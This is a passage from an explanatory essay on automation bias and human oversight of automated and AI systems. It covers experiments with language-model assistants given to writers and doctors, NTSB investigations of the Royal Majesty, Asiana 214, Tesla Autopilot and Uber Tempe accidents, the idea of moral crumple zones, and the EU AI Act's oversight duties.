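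Native language is another possible explanation. Two-thirds of the group with the functional model were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the group with the structural model. Rismani and colleagues found no significant effect of native language on how many flawed suggestions people accepted. But it could still affect the mistakes people made in their own sentences, and those mistakes counted towards the errors in the letters.

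Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have encouraged over-trust by making the assistant seem more competent. People who saw the longer video did find the assistant easier to use, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers also consider whether people with little time were sensibly putting speed ahead of polish.

Perhaps more importantly, participants in both groups said in interviews after the task that they had noticed errors in the suggestions, so they didn't need a video to learn that the assistant made mistakes. They needed to spot the mistake in the sentence in front of them. Knowing that a language model predicts likely continuations doesn't help with that, and knowing that the program filters its suggestions might lead someone to think it has removed the bad ones. The video could hardly explain that the researchers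 were adding errors on purpose, so even the fuller mental model left out the source of the errors.

Structural knowledge may be more useful when it allows people to predict failures. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it. If a driver knows that the system tracks the car in front, she can work out that it may speed up when that car leaves the lane. The explanation of the writing assistant did not help people predict its errors in this way.

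### Doctors with training in AI

AI literacy courses teach something broader than how one system works. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

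Doctors offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the gap on the three with flawed advice was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

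The trial shows that such a course doesn't make doctors immune to bad advice. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Some of the gap may also not be automation bias. A doctor who recognised all three errors and ignored the advice would still have lacked the correct advice that the other group received. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the effect of bad advice from the effect of lacking good advice.

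*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model if they also have AI-literacy training. That doesn't settle whether training reduces errors, because a course that made doctors readier to use AI could increase both what they gain from good advice and what they lose to bad advice. Researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to the course and then give both groups a mixture of good and bad recommendations. Without such trials, the evidence on general knowledge of AI is mostly correlational, like that from Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment.

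### Showing which cases are doubtful

An operator who knows that a system is right 90% of the time still has to decide whether to believe it in each case. One remedy is to show operators how far to trust each piece of advice as it arrives. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Those with the display had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

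In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models. They asked 72 doctors with AI training to assess six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

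Both groups had training in AI, so the course cannot explain this difference. But the signals combined a benchmark figure for how often ChatGPT is right in general with a traffic light marking where it may be wrong. The light seems more likely to be the cause, since a single figure for all six cases gives no reason to doubt ChatGPT on three of them in particular. To find out, Qazi and colleagues would have had to show some doctors only the figure and others only the light.

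A doctor can also benefit from the light without learning anything lasting about ChatGPT. The light acts as a second opinion on each recommendation, so if the hospital switched it off, she might be no better at finding errors than before.

Extra information about a recommendation doesn't always help people judge it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to decide whether 16 asking prices were reasonable. An AI system gave each person an overall verdict on each car, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

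| What participants saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| Overall and separate verdicts, with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

The last column shows how well participants told good advice from bad, which barely changed. The richer display made them follow the AI more often in general. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9% only because the AI was right more often than they were. Someone who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 75%.

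Seeing the separate verdicts changed participants' decisions only when the verdicts agreed with each other. Participants took agreement as a sign that the AI was right, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

This design makes the cause of the change clear, but it limits what we can learn from the experiment about case-by-case signals. Nobody could have used agreement to find the AI's errors, because agreement was unrelated to them. Outside the experiment, conflict between two sources is often a sign of trouble, so participants reasonably assumed the same here, but they were wrong. The traffic light in Qazi's trial, by contrast, came from models that had assessed the recommendation itself.

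Written explanations have a similarly mixed record. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite research suggesting that appropriate reliance depends on whether people can verify the AI's advice. In an experiment described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 real cases with help from a language model. Their accuracy improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A differential diagnosis, which lists several conditions that might explain the findings, made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. The difference might be due to how easily they could verify the advice, since a radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan and may find one that doesn't fit, while a list of conditions gives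 her less to check.

### Making people think before they accept

Some measures change the task rather than people's beliefs about the system. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt users and make them think before they can continue. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that Buçinca's group found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People tended to find the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome. An organisation that introduces one may therefore have trouble keeping it, since users who dislike an interruption will look for ways round it.

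In an experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before seeing the draft, some participants had to identify hidden assumptions in the AI's plan. Others had to work out how the result would change if the AI altered an important step. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to participants' mental workload. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. People who compared the exercises in a smaller interview study, however, thought the one about altered steps was more helpful.

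This result is some evidence against the claim that over-reliance comes from a faulty mental model. The exercise made participants examine one plan and taught them nothing general about how often the AI failed or on what kinds of task. They may have found a mistake in that plan, but they didn't need a better mental model of the system beforehand. The accountability experiment is further evidence against the claim.

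A question about assumptions worked when the word "Verify" on Skitka's display did not, because a question that a student has to answer is harder to ignore. She could read "Verify" and press the button anyway, and since the word appeared with every directive, it soon gave her no information.

Reducing over-reliance is not enough, because an interruption that makes people doubt everything will also lead them to reject some good advice. In the used-car experiment, participants overrode the AI when it was right in 20.8% of all decisions and when it was wrong in 9.7%, so they lost more by overriding it than they gained. A forcing function that made them more sceptical could have left them worse off.

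### Which kind of knowledge helps?

The evidence is strongest for knowing where a system fails. Students who had seen an aid miss faults watched for missed faults, while those who had seen it give wrong diagnoses checked its diagnoses. Pilots and doctors did better when signals distinguished doubtful advice from sound advice. In the assembly-line game by Bansal and colleagues, players earned more when the system's error boundary was easy to learn.

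Knowing how often a system fails seems to help less. A general warning can make people check more, as it did with the job applicants, but it left most of the Berlin students unprepared for the first missed fault. People who underrate their aid, as Skitka's students did, could even follow more of its errors if given a more accurate figure.

Knowing how a system works probably helps people only to the extent that it lets them predict the system's failures. That would explain why it seems to have helped drivers using cruise control but did not help people writing cover letters. The evidence for both results is thin, though, and one experiment with 48 people cannot rule out that a better explanation would have worked.

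Teaching people where a system fails helps only if the failures follow a pattern they can learn, and the errors in Skitka's simulator and in the writing assistant had none. A signal that rates the system's advice in each case can replace the pattern, but the signal will make mistakes too. As with the mammogram tool, a doctor who learns that a green light usually means sound advice has good reason to relax when she sees one, and she will then miss the errors that the light misses. If the models behind the light share a weakness with the model they are rating, those errors may be of the same kind, and she would have to learn where the light fails in order to catch them.

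## What do accident investigations show, and who produces the misunderstanding?

Accident investigators can often establish to the second what an operator did, but it is much harder to establish what she believed about the system at the time. Unlike experimenters, who can ask people about their beliefs before anything goes wrong, investigators have to reconstruct those beliefs afterwards, sometimes when the operator has died.

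### What an investigation can establish about a belief

Recorders show which switches a pilot moved and which mode the automation was in. Manuals and training records show what the pilot had a chance to learn. Survivors can testify, but they know how events turned out and may be trying to protect their job or their position in a court case. The most useful evidence often comes from colleagues. If other pilots of the same aircraft, who have no accident to explain, share a misunderstanding of a mode, the pilot who crashed probably had it too.

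Accident files cannot show how much a false belief raises the risk. If 40% of the pilots who crash misunderstand a certain mode, but so do 40% of the pilots who land safely, these figures give no reason to think the misunderstanding causes crashes. Investigators seldom have the figure for pilots who land safely, because nobody investigates an ordinary landing.

Investigators also know how the accident ended, which the operator did not. Dobbe uses the term hindsight bias for concentrating on what an operator did wrong instead of on what made sense in the circumstances. An investigator can pick out the few signals that mattered, but the operator received them one at a time, among many others that meant nothing. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the lessons of past disasters to AI and recommends assuming that operators generally acted in good faith and made the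 best judgements they could with the information they had. This starting assumption helps correct for hindsight bias, but the evidence from a particular accident can overturn it.

The NTSB investigated all four accidents below. It gives each accident a "probable cause" and recommends ways to prevent similar ones, but it does not decide who should pay damages. A notice at the front of the NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008) explains that US law bars people from using the Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

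### The *Royal Majesty* and the alarm that could not sound

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose cable.

The cable connecting the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna came apart about an hour after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and does not account for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. For the next 33 hours the autopilot steered by the estimated position while the wind and sea pushed the ship steadily off its track.

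The officers were wrong about what the system was doing, which is a form of mode confusion, though they seem to have known about the mode. They testified that they had not noticed the letters on this voyage, but their testimony also indicated that they had seen the letters before and knew what they meant. That is hard to reconcile with another part of the Board's report, which cites a "lack of knowledge" about the dead-reckoning mode as a sign of poor training.

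They also misunderstood when an alarm would fail. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. The officers had heard this alarm during earlier trouble with the GPS, and they relied on it. But once the GPS receiver was also dead reckoning from the same speed and heading data, the two positions were practically identical and the alarm could not sound. The officers had no easy way to discover their error, because they also expected the alarm to be silent when a voyage was going well.

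The captain required the officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot could only agree with it. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and would have revealed the error. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. The ship must have been many miles off its track by then, so he was probably mistaken about the comparison or its result. The Board concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

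The last two officers on watch also had evidence that did not come from the GPS. In the evening the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. The second officer, who took over at eight, never saw the next buoy but told the captain he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported high red lights to one side and then blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

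He knew of evidence against the map display but trusted the display anyway, which is the strong form of automation bias. Invented figures can help separate hindsight from fair criticism. Suppose that a ship's GPS is badly wrong on one voyage in 1,000, and that a ship on course fails to find a given buoy one time in 50. If a ship off course would always miss the buoy, an officer who misses it should put the chance of being off course at only about 5%. Suppose also that a ship off course would always see the red lights, while a ship on course would see something similar on one voyage in 100. If the two clues are independent, together they raise the chance to about 83%. An officer who had only missed the buoy could reasonably think that the map was probably right, but one who had also seen the red lights could not. Even a 5% chance of running aground with 1,509 people on board was reason enough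 to check the Loran-C.

The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB concluded that the officers "may have believed" they no longer needed a second source. The caution is appropriate because habit could also explain why they didn't check, since their earlier checks had never found anything.

### Asiana 214 and the throttle that stopped controlling speed

By the time of the grounding, mode confusion was an established subject in aviation research. In the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods surveyed airline pilots about their flight management computers and tested others in simulators. Experienced pilots managed routine tasks well but had gaps in their understanding of how the modes worked, which appeared mainly in unusual situations. Pilots also lost track of the current mode when the automation changed it without a direct command, for example when the plane reached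 a set altitude. Many did not know they had these gaps, so they had no reason to take precautions like those of Norman's calculator users, who pressed CLEAR several times because they knew they were unsure.

In July 2013 a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The aircraft had been too high on its approach, and the pilot flying it tried to descend faster. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes how his actions changed the automation's modes.

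| What the crew did | What they were trying to do | What the automation did |
|---|---|---|
| Selected a mode called flight level change | Descend faster | Began to climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | Stop the climb | Put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed |
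| Switched off the two flight directors, which display steering guidance, but not at the same time | Follow the airline's informal practice | Left the autothrottle in HOLD |

If both flight directors had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling speed and kept the aircraft at the correct 137 knots. Instead the engines stayed at idle and the speed kept falling. None of the three pilots, two at the controls and one observing, noticed the change to HOLD. They became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to abort the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet, which was too late.

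The Board wrote that the pilot's "faulty mental model of the airplane's automation logic" had led him to switch off speed control by accident. That diagnosis has better support than most. KQED reported that, according to Asiana, the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough. AIN's *Asiana 214*, an aviation news report, says an Asiana instructor knew of at least three earlier cases in which the autothrottle had confused pilots. An Informa Markets article says even the ground instructor who had taught the captain's class did not understand this feature.

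The autothrottle's low-speed protection was easy to misunderstand. According to the Informa Markets article, a disconnected autothrottle would activate and add power if the aircraft got too slow, but an autothrottle in HOLD would not. A pilot who knew only the first fact could reasonably infer that the aircraft would always keep itself from getting too slow.

However, an NTSB investigator, Roger Cox, pointed out that Boeing had used the same logic on all its widebody aircraft since the early 1980s. Many of their pilots probably misunderstood it and, if so, the misunderstanding must usually have been harmless. This pilot had only 33 hours' experience in the 777. The NTSB also attributed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

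The accident began when the pilot, trying to control the descent himself, selected a mode that made the aircraft climb. This mistake was not automation bias, over-trust or diffused responsibility, because he was neither following automated advice nor leaving the descent to somebody else. He later expected the autothrottle to control the speed, which is closer to over-trust. If Hawley is right, the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18, described earlier, is a clearer example of mode confusion without these problems, because the director had tried to keep the decision to fire with humans. Mode confusion can therefore cause an accident even when the operator is suspicious of the automation and feels fully responsible for the outcome. An organisation that worked only on its operators' trust and sense of duty would leave mode confusion unaddressed.

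### What did the driver at Williston know?

The Tesla driver died in the 2016 crash near Williston, so investigators had the car's data log but could not interview him. The NTSB's report lists the truck driver's failure to yield first in the probable cause, followed by the Tesla driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation".

The data support the conclusion that the driver relied too much on Autopilot. It was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the system detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages to hold the wheel and sounded six chimes. The driver set his speed to 74 mph just under two minutes before the crash and did nothing after that, although he could have seen the truck in time to act.

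The Board also concluded that his pattern of use indicated "a lack of understanding of system limitations", but this inference is weaker. Tesla had written in the owner's manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, and that drivers must be fully attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. The road at Williston had side roads and driveways. In the sentence before its conclusion, the Board wrote that the driver "either did not know of or did not heed" this guidance. If he knew of it and ignored it, he may have understood the limitations. Tesla's president, for example, answered emails while Autopilot drove and knew that he was breaking the rules.

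If the driver held a false belief, it was most likely about where the system fails, since Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic. He may also have misjudged his own role, despite the repeated messages. Each time a driver touched the wheel, the warning stopped and Autopilot kept running, sometimes for nearly six minutes before the next warning. A driver could easily conclude from this that touching the wheel occasionally was enough.

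The investigators could not determine why he was inattentive. Kahn and colleagues write that he had been watching a film, but the NTSB found no evidence that he was using any of his devices. Its checks of his phone and one of his laptops were inconclusive because both were damaged.

The Board criticised the design for allowing him to disengage for so long and to use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. The car had the map data to distinguish types of road, but Tesla had not used it to restrict Autopilot. After the crash, Tesla made the warnings come sooner and had the steering function switch off after three of them, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor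 Semitrailer*, 2020). The Board had by then published a report of Autopilot's weakness with crossing traffic, but such reports do not reach most people who drive the car.

### Whose model was wrong in Tempe?

In the other three accidents, investigators had at least some reason to suspect a false belief. The Uber test driver in Tempe, who was looking at her phone when the car hit a pedestrian in 2018, may have thought the car would stop for anyone in the road. Or she may have known it might not and looked at her phone anyway out of boredom. She had been operating the vehicle for only about 19 minutes, according to the abstract of the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

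The software's model of the road (in Leveson's terms, the controller's process model), by contrast, was clearly wrong. Radar detected the pedestrian about 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software first classed her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Fortune (2019) quotes the Board's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

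Uber's managers had a poor model of their test drivers. They disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving and relied on the test driver to intervene. Five months before the crash, they cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Streetsblog USA reported that the programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, and Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the job would be for drivers. Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people cannot stay watchful for long when almost nothing happens.

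### Where the wrong models came from

The makers of the *Royal Majesty*'s equipment misunderstood each other's machines. Raytheon programmed its GPS receiver to mark position data as invalid whenever it was dead reckoning, and its engineers assumed any receiving device would check the mark. STN Atlas's engineers did not program their autopilot to check it, because they assumed a device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would never send dead-reckoned positions. A system-mode code for dead reckoning would have exposed the misunderstanding, but the industry's data standard did not have one.

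STN Atlas had also heard, while the ship was under construction, that Loran-C would take over if the GPS signal failed, but the cruise line had the receiver set to switch to dead reckoning instead. The designers therefore expected Loran-C to take over and the officers expected an alarm, but losing the signal triggered neither. An officer would have needed to understand a data format to work out why the alarm was silent.

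A louder alarm would have been a simpler remedy than teaching the officer more about the system. The receiver had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected it. The NTSB also faulted the training. STN Atlas offered classes and simulator sessions, but the cruise line had not bought any. The second officer had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using the equipment under their supervision, so he had probably seen very little of how it behaved when something failed.

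In the Asiana investigation, the Board found that neither Boeing's documentation nor the airline's training adequately described how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible and did not encourage them to fly by hand on ordinary flights. The Board thought more practice flying by hand would probably have helped the pilot notice the falling speed and add power. Designers had intended the aircraft's low-speed alert for cruising at altitude, not for landing.

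Dobbe draws on Leveson for a general lesson: "Operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs." Anyone who wants fewer errors should therefore change the environment. The design principles Dobbe lists from Leveson include giving operators more than one way to keep the system safe, giving them enough time and feedback to act in steps, and making their mistakes visible while they can still reverse them. An earlier approach alert would have shown the Asiana crew their mistake in time to reverse it, whatever they believed about HOLD. Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said that designers trying to compensate for unreliable people had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types" (WGBH, 2014).

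Dobbe adds that operators often have good reasons to depart from the designers' procedures. They may be short of time or have learned something about the system that its designers did not know. After an accident, an investigator can call any such departure an error. Applying that label to Asiana's informal practice with the flight directors could be misleading, because the practice would have restored speed control if the crew had carried it out fully.

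A product's name can mislead people before they have used the product. Drivers in the survey described earlier expected more of "Autopilot" than of any other name. In its investigations of Tesla's system, NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part, Kahn and colleagues report. Tesla responded in December 2023 by recalling two million cars for a software update that added alerts and checks. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It also opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that Tesla had misled consumers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability".

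A ruling about a misleading name concerns what ordinary buyers would think, and does not establish what any particular driver thought or that the name caused a crash. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a specific crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed a young woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had looked away from the road to find a phone he had dropped. The jury assigned him 67% of the responsibility and Tesla 33%, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Much like the Board at Williston, the jury treated a careless driver and a badly designed system as compatible explanations.

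### Who takes the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2016 working paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person closest to an automated system can be blamed for its failure despite having had little control over it. Elish named this after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

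The British Post Office scandal fits the description closely. Kahn and colleagues recount that 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted after a faulty accounting system reported losses at the branches they ran. Some protested that the figures were wrong, but the people pursuing them over-trusted the software. Teaching these sub-postmasters more about the system's limits would not have protected them.

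Tempe is a harder test of the idea. The investigators faulted Uber as well as the driver, and traced the company's failings to an "inadequate safety culture". Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, which quickly reached a settlement with the victim's family, Streetsblog SF (2019) reported. But a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

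Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits the legal outcome better than it fits the accident. Only the driver faced criminal charges, although Uber had removed the second person from the car, disabled the emergency braking and tested software that made no allowance for jaywalkers. But the driver did have control of the car before the crash. The brakes and steering worked, watching the road was her job, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the force of the impact. A driver who had been watching the road and still had no time to react would be a much clearer example of a moral crumple zone.

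There is a good case for holding operators answerable. The pedestrian had not agreed to take part in a test, and the driver was paid to protect her. Accountability can also reduce errors, as it did in the experiment where participants had to justify their accuracy. And if a bad environment excuses the operator, it is hard to see why it should not also excuse everyone else, including engineers with deadlines and managers with investors and competitors. The *Royal Majesty*'s display was poorly designed, but that did not cause the second officer to tell the captain he had seen a buoy when he had not.

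Leveson's lesson is compatible with this because it concerns how to prevent the next error, and a company can redesign a job without deciding that the last person to do it was blameless. Blame does do harm, because people who fear punishment stop reporting mistakes. Dobbe therefore recommends Dekker's proposal that organisations settle in advance who will judge a risky act, how they will judge it and how the person concerned can appeal. The strongest objection to what happened after Tempe is that prosecutors held only one party criminally responsible, the one with the least power to change how Uber ran its tests.

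### What European law asks for

Legislators have begun to write these concerns into law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

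The experiments on training suggest that some of these duties will help more than others. Understanding a system's limits should help if it includes knowing which cases the system gets wrong. There is less support for making overseers aware of automation bias, because lessons on it had mixed results. Article 14 does not itself require providers to test whether overseers understand the system, so a company in Tesla's position might argue that a manual full of warnings had enabled them to understand it. The duty to build safeguards into the design, where that is technically feasible, looks more promising, because a system that will not switch on where it is unsafe protects even users who have never read the manual.

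Dobbe notes Kak and Green's broader 2021 criticism that requirements for human oversight can become a way of "rubber stamping" harmful systems. An organisation could appoint an overseer, give her a few seconds for each decision, and then blame her when something goes wrong. Article 26 offers some protection, since an overseer with no time to check decisions arguably lacks the support the law requires.

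These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have to meet certain EU safety rules. Even then, Article 14 will not directly govern cars, aircraft or ships' equipment. For those, the EU only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for each industry.
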